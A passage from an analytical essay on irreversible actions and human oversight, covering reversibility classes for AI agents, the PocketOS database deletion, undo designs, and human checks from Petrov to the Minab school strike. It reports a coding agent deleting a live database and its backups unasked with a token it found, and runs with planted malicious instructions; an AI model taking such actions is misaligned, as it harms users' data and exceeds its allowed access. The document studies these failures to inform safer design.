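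Even an accurate and well-known mechanism needs a limit on the harm it can do, because nobody can measure a very low rate of wrong firings in advance. On the day of the DAO attack, Buterin advised keeping most contracts below about $10 million until programmers had more experience. Schelling suggested dividing a large threat into small ones, so that each side can learn from the first few whether the other is serious. Someone who wants to stop a man from kicking a dog, he wrote, should threaten a modest punishment for each step towards it. A mistake about the first step then does little harm, and there is time to correct the trigger before the next.

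Limiting what is at stake also makes the commitment easier to believe. The DAO held so much of Ethereum's currency that most miners preferred to break the rules, and an opponent may similarly doubt that any government would leave a doomsday machine switched on. Even if the opponent believed it, the damage the machine could do would still be unlimited, and a perfect sensor would not change that.

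## What it takes to make an action reversible

If nobody gains from a mechanism being unstoppable, its designers can try to make its effects reversible. Reversibility is hard to define because time runs only one way, so any loss is in a sense irreversible, as Sunstein observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). Restoring every record in a database does not give its users back the day they spent without it. A usable definition has to specify what must return to its earlier state and who must be able to return it.

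### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, define reversibility for AI agents, programs built on language models that can edit files, run commands and send messages for a user. In their account, a change can be restored exactly only if three conditions hold:

1. Somebody or something recorded the earlier state in full.
2. Whoever made the change can already write that state back, without another person's help.
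3. No outsider has seen the changed state, received it or acted on it.

A detailed log of everything an agent did may meet only the first condition. A message to a customer fails the third as soon as the customer reads it, even if the sender can still delete it from the server.

Unlike restoration, compensation leaves things different from before, in a way the owner accepts and at a limited cost known beforehand. Binance's payments to customers in October 2025 were compensation, because customers received money instead of the tokens Binance's software had sold. Waghmare and Sufi add that a refund button does not by itself make an action compensable, since the refund may not cover everything the action caused.

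They sort actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each.

| Class | What recovery takes | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the earlier state, with all three conditions met | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
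| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall it or make up for it | Never act alone |

An action with several effects belongs in the class of its least reversible effect. The software treats any action it does not recognise as irreversible, which is a sensible default for cases nobody listed.

### The PocketOS deletion

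On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

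The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found a login credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage disk that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required a token, a kind of password for programs, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and Crane says nobody there knew it also worked for every other command, including deletion.

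The agent then sent a single command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. It had assumed that the volume belonged only to the staging environment, but the volume held the live database. The API did not require confirmation, and the command deleted the data in nine seconds.

Crane asked the agent why it had done this, and it listed the rules it had broken. That list is weak evidence of its reasons, because a language model composes such an explanation afterwards. One of the rules it quoted prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that keeps track of versions of code. Deleting a volume is not a git command, so the action was outside the rule's wording, though plainly within its purpose, like the man with the blanket in Fuller's railway station.

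The backups disappeared too. According to Crane, Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, and its documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's version, that the command also deleted the entries for the backups, which made them look unavailable on the customer's screen. Either way, this was a common-cause failure, since one command removed both the data and its backups.

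The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Accounts differ on whether PocketOS recovered all its data. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months, and an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) mentions "significant data loss". Both match what Crane wrote on the Saturday, before the recovery. On the Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes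 once Cooper was involved. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. The later accounts are more credible because Crane had just attacked Railway publicly and contacted lawyers, so he had little reason to exaggerate Railway's success.

The data came from "disaster backups", which Railway keeps at another site in case it loses a data centre. A full record of the earlier state had existed all along, but PocketOS did not know about it and could not restore it. By Waghmare and Sufi's definitions, the deletion was hard to recover from rather than irreversible, although the recovery did not undo Saturday's disruption to the rental firms.

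Railway's dashboard, the web page where customers manage their services, already gave them 48 hours to cancel a deletion. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May that volumes deleted through the API would now get the same 48 hours. The company also began to delay the deletion of backups. It promised to show more clearly how much access each token gives, because customers could easily create one with full access by mistake, even though narrower tokens already existed.

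Railway had already seen a similar case. On 13 April, another customer had used the same command to delete the wrong volume, as antjanlaban (2026) relates in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's forum. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The thread does not mention disaster backups. That customer's post got one reply, while Crane's drew more than 6.8 million views. There may have been no usable copy in the earlier case, but customers cannot count on recovery when it depends on the hosting company's staff.

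### When an undo destroys later work

Even with a perfect copy of the earlier state, restoring it can do harm. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's edit change a text file, and in some trials a second writer then changed the file as well. They compared three ways of undoing the agent's edit:

- Putting back the whole earlier file removed the agent's edit, but it also erased the second writer's work every time.
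- Putting back the earlier file only if nobody had touched it since the agent's edit protected the second writer's work, but left the agent's edit in place.
- Merging, which compares the versions and removes only the agent's edit, worked when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the program left the file alone for a person to sort out.

The same thing happened with databases. An agent created a table, and somebody else added a row to it. The obvious way to undo the agent's action was to delete the table, but this also deleted the row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a test that only compared the two states would have counted the undo as a success.

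In Git, the usual undo steps back by one saved version. If a colleague had saved a version after the agent, the undo removed the colleague's version from the project's history and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file remained on disk. The undo also failed, less obviously, when the agent had saved its work in the middle of a merge, because it restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was under way.

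PocketOS must have faced a version of this problem. Its customers had been working from the three-month-old copy since Saturday, so anything they entered that weekend was missing from the recovered database. Replacing the copy with the recovered database would have erased those entries, causing a second, smaller loss. Even a perfect backup becomes less useful as people keep working after a mistake, because restoring it exactly erases everything they have done since.

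### How reliable the labels are

Sorting actions by reversibility helps only if the labels are right. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can use and classed 333 as having no effect. Of the other 203, they classed 115 as irreversible and only 31 as restorable.

Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Only 75 ratings matched the original labels, while 67 were more severe and six were milder. The check was not independent, because Sufi is one of the paper's two authors and mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed. The review confirmed 28 of 34 labels of "no effect" and 30 of 34 labels of "irreversible", but only one of 31 labels of "restorable".

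"Restorable" is the only one of the five labels that lets an agent change things first and tell people later, but it is also the least reliable. This is partly because it depends on the surroundings as well as the tool, such as who might have seen the change and who has the authority to reverse it. For example, when Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened a browser tab containing unsaved text, Chromium and Firefox restored text typed into a plain box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text from a more elaborate editor.

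The paper also tests what the labels would do in practice, using records of 2,158 earlier agent runs. In 949 of these, testers had planted malicious instructions in material that the agent read. Waghmare and Sufi used the records, rather than new runs, to work out where their rules would have stopped each run to ask a person for approval.

The planted instructions achieved their goal in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of them. Their rules would have stopped that action in all 29, whereas a simpler rule requiring the agent to ask before every change would have stopped it in 18. The researchers' rules would have stopped the other 11 only because they include the assumption that visiting a web page may disclose information once the agent has read any data, since a web address can itself carry data to whoever runs the site.

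The rules did not reduce interruptions. In the 1,209 ordinary runs, they would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule. All the runs used one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was well over a year old by then. The result is a good reason to treat disclosure as a separate kind of irreversible harm, but it does not show that reversibility labels let agents work with less supervision.

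### What it is worth to wait

Delaying an action can prevent an irreversible mistake. Economists first put a value on such delay when studying decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness before anyone knew how much people would come to value it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

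A planner deciding whether to build a road through an old forest might replace each uncertain quantity with its average and build if the average benefit exceeds the average cost. Henry proved that this method leads to too many irreversible decisions, even for a planner who does not mind risk. It ignores that the planner can still build the road after waiting but cannot restore the forest once the road is built. The value of keeping the choice open until more is known is called option value.

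Suppose that an irreversible action gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 50 otherwise. Acting now gives, on average,

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

This is positive, so a planner who looks only at averages will act. Now suppose that waiting costs 2 and reveals which case holds. The planner then acts only in the good case and does nothing in the bad one, which gives

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 − 2 = 7

Waiting gives 7 and acting now gives 4, so waiting is better by 3. Waiting would give 9 if the delay did no harm, so it is better as long as the delay reduces its value by less than 5. That 5 is the average loss that waiting avoids, a 0.1 chance of the bad case times a loss of 50.

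The same figures can put a price on an undo. If the planner acts at once and can reverse the bad case at a total cost of 20, including any harm done in the meantime, the average is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

An undo that costs 20 is therefore as good as a delay that costs 2, because the planner uses the delay every time and the undo only one time in ten. The rarer the mistakes, the better an undo compares with a delay. If only one case in 100 is bad, the undo could cost 200 and still match the delay, but doing nothing would then cost less than either, since the bad case costs only 50.

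Waiting has value only if somebody learns something. If the delay reveals the bad case only one time in five, it is worth 1 instead of 5. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* points out that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. This seriously limits the value of delay in unanticipated cases, because nobody knows what to look for. The Soyuz escape system fired 27 minutes after the launch was called off, and the people around the rocket learned nothing in that time that would have warned them.

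Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* examines projects in which only an irreversible commitment brings new information. A company may not find out whether a deep mine is profitable until it has dug one. The argument for waiting does not apply to such projects in its usual form, though it may still be a reason to dig a small shaft first.

### Designs that leave a way back

Engineers and lawmakers have several ways to delay an action or make it easier to undo. These methods differ mainly in when somebody would notice a mistake.

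**Delay before effect.** The mechanism announces what it will do and then waits. *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, also by Abdelwahab, describes Railway's version. The program schedules the deletion for 48 hours later, emails the administrators, and waits until somebody cancels or the time runs out. If the program fails, it clears the scheduled deletion and leaves the data in place.

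The published code has a weaker default elsewhere. If a request does not specify the delay or the user's name, the program deletes the volume immediately. A case the programmers had not foreseen might well lack such information, and here the omission leads to the irreversible action. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier instead treats anything unrecognised as irreversible and refers it to a person.

The length of the delay matters too. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon. If nobody had noticed until Monday, a 48-hour window would have closed. The DAO's 28-day delay gave its investors time to argue about a rescue and carry one out.

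Soft deletion hides an item at once but keeps it recoverable for a while, as a computer's recycle bin does. It has an advantage over an announced delay because people notice that something is missing while they can still get it back. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so even an hour of soft deletion would have been enough.

The protection has to cover every way of destroying the data. Railway protected data deleted through the dashboard but not through the API, and a gap remained after it fixed that. In May 2026, a customer who had replaced a volume learned that the 48-hour protection covered deleted volumes but not wiped ones, according to *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026).

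**Separate backups.** A backup helps only if it survives whatever destroys the original. Months after the PocketOS case, Railway's customer guide *Back Up and Restore Postgres* still warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. It recommends that customers also export copies and store them elsewhere, practise restoring one, and record how long the restore took and how old the copy was. Those two figures show how long a business would be without its data and how much recent work it would lose.

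The guide describes two ways to restore data, the second of which is easier to reverse. Restoring a snapshot of a volume deletes any newer snapshots, so somebody who picks the wrong date may lose the snapshot they needed. Restoring a database to a chosen moment creates a second database and leaves the first running. The owner can then compare the two and copy only the missing rows into the original, which also preserves later work.

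Making an irreversible change in small steps can limit the damage. Suppose that a company has to update 100,000 machines, and the update will destroy the data on one machine in 1,000. Updating them all at once would destroy the data on about 100 machines. If the company updates 1,000 first and waits, it has a 63 per cent chance of seeing the fault, and it loses the data on about one machine. A fault that affects one machine in 100,000 would probably go unnoticed in this first group, but it would destroy the data on only about one machine in total. The method fails for faults that show up everywhere at the same moment, such as an error in handling a particular date.

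In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers all at once. It withdrew the update from its servers after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had crashed by then. Withdrawing the update did not repair them. Many could not start up properly to receive the correction, so technicians had to fix them by hand.

Small steps can also add up to something irreversible, even if somebody has approved each one. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes an "irreversibility budget" for military AI agents. Each action gets a score from 0 to 1, and the agent must stop for new authorisation when the total reaches a limit the commander has set. The scores are hard to set because somebody has to assign them before knowing how the actions will combine.

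American stock exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent. At 20 per cent they close for the day. A pause gives people time to find out whether prices are falling for a reason or because trading programs are reacting to one another. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the price of one important futures contract recovered after a pause of only five seconds in its trading.

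A pause does not reverse the trades that came before it. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled only trades priced more than 60 per cent away from pre-crash levels, so a seller who had lost 59 per cent got nothing back. Pauses can also make a fall worse. China introduced them in January 2016. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the market moved 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 per cent. The market hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, apparently in part because investors hurried to sell before it closed. The regulator then suspended the scheme.

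An expiry date switches a mechanism off after a set time unless somebody renews it. Self-destructing mines work this way, as do laws that lapse after a few years. An expiry date does not undo anything, but it limits the mechanism's chances to misfire and disarms it if its owners forget about it. Expiry is also automatic, and it can happen at a bad time. In December 2018 an expired software certificate in Ericsson equipment cut off mobile data for millions of customers of the British network O2 for most of a day.

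### What an undo cannot do

None of these designs can reverse a death or make people forget what they have learned. If a program publishes a patient's medical records, the hospital can take down the page and pay compensation, but it cannot make the records secret again. Only measures that work before the action can help with such effects, and a backup may even do harm by giving people false confidence.

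Being able to undo an action can also cause problems. A customer can receive goods, falsely claim that they never arrived, and have the bank reverse the card payment. Restoring a database from a copy made before an employee was dismissed may give that employee access again. Soft deletion keeps information that its owner wanted to destroy, so a thief who gets in during those 48 hours can still take it. Being able to undo a mechanism's effects also reduces any commitment value it has, as Ethereum's users found.

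A delay can also defeat the purpose of the mechanism. A fire system can wait 20 seconds for people to leave, but an airbag must inflate immediately. Even when there is time to wait, waiting may lose some of the benefit of acting. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes that this loss is often gradual, but that a delay sometimes means missing the opportunity altogether.

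Inaction can be irreversible too. Henry's planner could build the road a year later, but a doctor who waits for a test result may not get another chance to treat the patient. Suppose that waiting, in the earlier example, also brings a 10 per cent chance of losing a further 100. This adds an expected loss of 10 to a delay worth at most 5, so it is better to act at once, despite the risk of losing 50. In the launch-pad fire of 1983, the Soyuz escape system pulled two cosmonauts clear only seconds before their rocket exploded. Waiting another ten seconds to confirm the emergency would probably have killed them both.

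## Human judgement at the point of action

If nobody can undo a mechanism's effect, the remaining safeguard is a person who can stop the mechanism before it acts. The California judges in *Ceballos* objected that a spring gun has no such person, and most governments in the talks on autonomous weapons want to keep one. A trigger responds only to a few measured quantities, while a person can also know what the mechanism is for, notice that the present case is not the kind its designers meant, and withhold the action. Someone who only confirms that a reading has passed its limit adds no such judgement, because the sensor has already made that check.

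### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The satellites monitored American missile fields for the glare of rocket engines. The screens showed one launch, then four more, and the computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he told them it was a false alarm.

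Petrov explained his reasoning in interviews many years later. Soviet officers expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense as the start of a war. He was an engineer who knew the system well, and he thought it had been rushed into service and still had faults. The staff watching the satellite images could not see any missiles. Ground radars had not detected any either, though this meant little at first, because real missiles would still have been below the horizon. Petrov put the odds of a false alarm at only about even, and he had to wait about 15 minutes before the radars could prove him right. Investigators later blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

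Petrov could have been more confident that the alarm was false. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of an American attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000, that only one attack in 100 would begin with five missiles, and that the new system produced a false alarm like this one on one night in 1,000. A false alarm was then 10,000 times as likely as a five-missile attack. Even if the tensions of September 1983 made an attack 100 times more likely, a false alarm was still the more likely explanation by 100 to one.

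Petrov used knowledge that was not built into the trigger, which is why people often cite him in favour of human checks. But most of the details come from Petrov himself, and he could not have launched anything. Officers above him would also have had to believe the warning, and the radars would soon have shown that it was false.

Petrov's best argument, that a real attack would involve more than five missiles, also depended on the false attack being small. It would have been useless on 9 November 1979, when screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, displayed a full-scale Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. American officers identified the error within minutes by checking with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing.

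### Vincennes, the Patriots and Überlingen

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both airliners and Iranian fighters. It was Iran Air Flight 655, on its scheduled route to Dubai. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked its climb correctly, but crew members told Captain Will Rogers that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The aircraft did not answer radio warnings. About seven minutes after take-off, Rogers fired two missiles, which killed all 290 people aboard.

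The Navy's investigators found that the recorded data showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code. They attributed the crew's reports to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack interpret the evidence to match. Petrov and the *Vincennes* crew both gave more weight to their expectations than to their instruments, and Petrov's expectations happened to be right.

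In two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, by contrast, the people involved trusted the machine too much. On 23 March, the software of an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew thought they were the target and had about a minute to decide. They fired and killed both airmen. British investigators found that the software's criteria for identifying such missiles were very broad, that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and that the battery lacked the communications equipment that would have given its crew a wider picture.

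Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy jet and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to be ready without meaning to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while the batteries had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software misclassified one friendly flight in 10,000, it would produce about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. The Army had trained its operators to trust the software, which might be sensible under a heavy missile attack but was dangerous when so many friendly aircraft were flying.

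People can also override an automatic system when it is right. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying mostly schoolchildren and a DHL cargo Boeing were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had TCAS, a collision-avoidance device that coordinates with the other aircraft's unit so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. A Swiss air traffic controller was working alone at two workstations during maintenance that had disabled part of the radar software and the main telephone lines. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

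The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard. The controller did not know what instructions TCAS had given either crew. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise, because it coordinates the instructions it gives the two crews, and these are safe only if both crews follow them.

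### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gives two death tolls: Amnesty International's count of 156, including 120 children, and Iranian state media's figure of at least 168 children and 14 teachers. The Pentagon has not published the findings of its investigation, so accounts of what went wrong rely mainly on unnamed officials.

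They largely agree about the underlying error. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and by 2016 a wall separated it from the base, but the American targeting database still listed it as military. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, says that an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the target, and confidence in the military classification stayed high. The reviews failed together because they all relied on the same record.

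The accounts differ on the role of AI. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets, generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials blamed human analysts and said AI might well have noticed the changes in the satellite images. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays Bloomberg's sources, who said some staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. In NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*, David Petraeus, a retired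 general and former CIA director, said he believed a human had decided with AI's help.

Another disagreement is about what the reviewers could have known. Albergotti writes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target. But Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, reports that CNN's sources said the targeting platform carried alerts that records needed checking, and that commanders in a hurry set them aside. Both accounts could be true if the people examining the images never saw the alerts. The officials and the company also have obvious reasons to blame each other.

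In all these accounts, people approved the target, but they had very little time. Staff had to assess more than 1,000 potential targets within days. An officer who spent three 16-hour days approving 1,000 targets would have had less than three minutes for each. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site.

### The ironies of automation

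In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why people make poor supervisors of automatic systems. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which is often the hardest part. The operator has to take over when something has gone wrong, after long periods without practice. A manual operator might arrive a quarter of an hour early to get a feel for the process, but an operator called in suddenly has to act on very little information.

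Monitoring an automatic system is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching for more than about half an hour when little happened on the display. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. And if engineers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, it is hard to see how the operator could tell which of its decisions are wrong, so Bainbridge called monitoring them an "impossible task".

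The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 is a common example. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* describes how a minor fault disconnected the autopilot over the Atlantic, and the pilots had to fly by hand at an altitude where they rarely did so. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people aboard died.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for other evidence. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges during a simulated flight. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid did not report an event that the gauges showed, students with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, about 65 per cent of students followed it, although the experimenters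 had told them the gauges were completely reliable.

Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong automated advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 per cent of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20 per cent right and the most experienced about 46 per cent.

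### Approval fatigue

Programs that ask permission before acting can wear people down until they approve requests without reading them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) calls this approval fatigue and points out that asking too seldom allows irreversible damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request did not make clear what the action would do. For example, a user who approves running a setup script also approves whatever code is inside it.

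*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a human reviewer can make a system less safe. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, one of them dangerous. If a filter refers only five actions to the reviewer, there is, say, an 80 per cent chance that the dangerous one is among them, and a fresh reviewer stops it 90 per cent of the time, so the overall chance of stopping it is 72 per cent. If the reviewer sees all 500 actions, the dangerous one is certainly among them, but a tired reviewer would have to catch it more than 72 per cent of the time to do better.

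In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested three ways of asking for permission. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other 7 were overreach, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

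One group approved or refused every action. They approved 40 per cent of the overreach, or 32 per cent excluding a harmless-looking call to an airport, and spent about eight seconds on each decision. In a second group, a language model handled eight of the required actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all the overreach. These participants made fewer decisions and spent about twelve seconds on each, but they approved slightly more of the overreach, 46 per cent.

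The third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" rather than "allow" or "never". In this group, 60 per cent of the overreach went ahead, most of it because participants approved it when asked. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected.

Fatigue alone cannot explain these results, because the people with the fewest requests did not make the strictest decisions. Eighteen requests in about eleven minutes may be too few to tire anyone. The participants also had nothing of their own at stake, and some may have liked the idea of a $25 airport lounge pass. But a person who reads each request can still approve an action nobody asked for, so reducing the number of requests is only part of the solution.

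Experienced users may supervise agents differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often, but also interrupt the agent more often. But an interruption can prevent an irreversible action only if it comes first, and PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds.

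### Jets that pull up by themselves

Sometimes the person is the least reliable part of the system. American F-16 fighters carry an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which compares the jet's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If the jet is about to pass the last point where it could safely climb away, the computer rolls the wings level and pulls up hard without asking the pilot. According to its developer, Lockheed Martin, 26 per cent of F-16 losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths had been caused by pilots flying working aircraft into the ground.

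The US Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in 2014, and by the early 2020s its makers credited it with saving at least eleven pilots and ten aircraft. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn. The jet dived towards the desert while an instructor in another aircraft shouted at the student to recover, and the system pulled it out. Asking for approval first would have been useless, because the student was unconscious, and any pilot alert enough to answer would already have pulled up.

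The system also does little harm when it acts unnecessarily, because the jet climbs for only a few seconds and the pilot can override it. By the threshold rule for safety devices, if a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a needless climb, the system should act on a 0.1 per cent chance of a crash. Its designers made it act only when a crash was much more likely than that, because pilots would distrust a device that kept interfering and might switch it off.

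MCAS, a flight control program on Boeing's 737 MAX, pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the aircraft was pointing too steeply upwards. Faulty readings set it off repeatedly on two flights, one in 2018 and one in 2019, and 346 people died. The program's safety depended on pilots recognising the problem and correcting it within seconds. Boeing had assumed they would, but had left the program out of their manuals.

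### Learning when some mistakes are permanent

Computer scientists have studied how often a machine would have to ask for help if it could not afford a serious mistake. Most learning programs try different actions and keep those that work, which is no use if the wrong one causes a catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider a learner that faces T situations in turn. In each, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. If μₜ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t, the chance of getting through every round is

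μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

The learner's regret is the value of this product for the mentor minus its value for the learner. The learner never observes μₜ, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues also assume that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do in the present one.

Even with this assumption, the first result is negative. If the learner asks the mentor for help in an ever smaller share of rounds, then in the worst case its regret approaches 1, which means it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would never have caused.

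The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and makes the right action in each one independent of the rest. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 requests for help. In at least nine sections out of ten, the learner never asks for help, so it has to guess and is wrong about half the time, which comes to about 450,000 wrong guesses. In the proof, each wrong guess can carry an average risk of 1 in 40,000. The chance of surviving them all is about (1 − 1/40,000)^450,000, or roughly 1 in 77,000.

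The second result is more hopeful. If the mentor follows a policy simple enough for ordinary methods to learn, there is an algorithm whose regret and rate of requests both approach zero. It mostly follows the policies that have best matched the mentor so far, and occasionally asks the mentor at random. Before taking an action, it also asks if the situation is too different from every case in which the mentor has shown it that action.

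Meeting the guarantee can still require many requests for help. The upper limit on requests grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of features that describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit for a million rounds would be about 100,000 requests with one feature and about 720,000 with ten. A real learner might need far fewer.

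*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to environments where actions have lasting effects and the learner is never reset. The algorithm's regret and its number of requests for help both grow more slowly than time.

A learner of this kind asks for help only if an unusual case looks unusual in its inputs. On the Soyuz launch pad, the gyroscope angle matched that of a rocket veering off course, so a learner with no other input would not have asked. The theory also assumes a mentor who always answers in time and never gets tired.

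In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose that an AI agent must pause if it lacks required information, cannot confirm the current state, or has no explicit approval for a high-impact action. In tests on 144 scenarios, enforcing these pauses blocked between 87.5 and 91 per cent of hazardous actions. An agent's designers still have to list which actions count as high-impact.

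### When a human check works

A human check is worth having only if it prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose that a share w of a mechanism's proposed actions are wrong, and that a person stops a share h of those but also mistakenly stops a share f of the right ones. Let C be the cost of a wrong firing, L the cost of a failure to fire, and d the cost of the delay in each case. The check is worthwhile if

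w × h × C > (1 − w) × f × L + d

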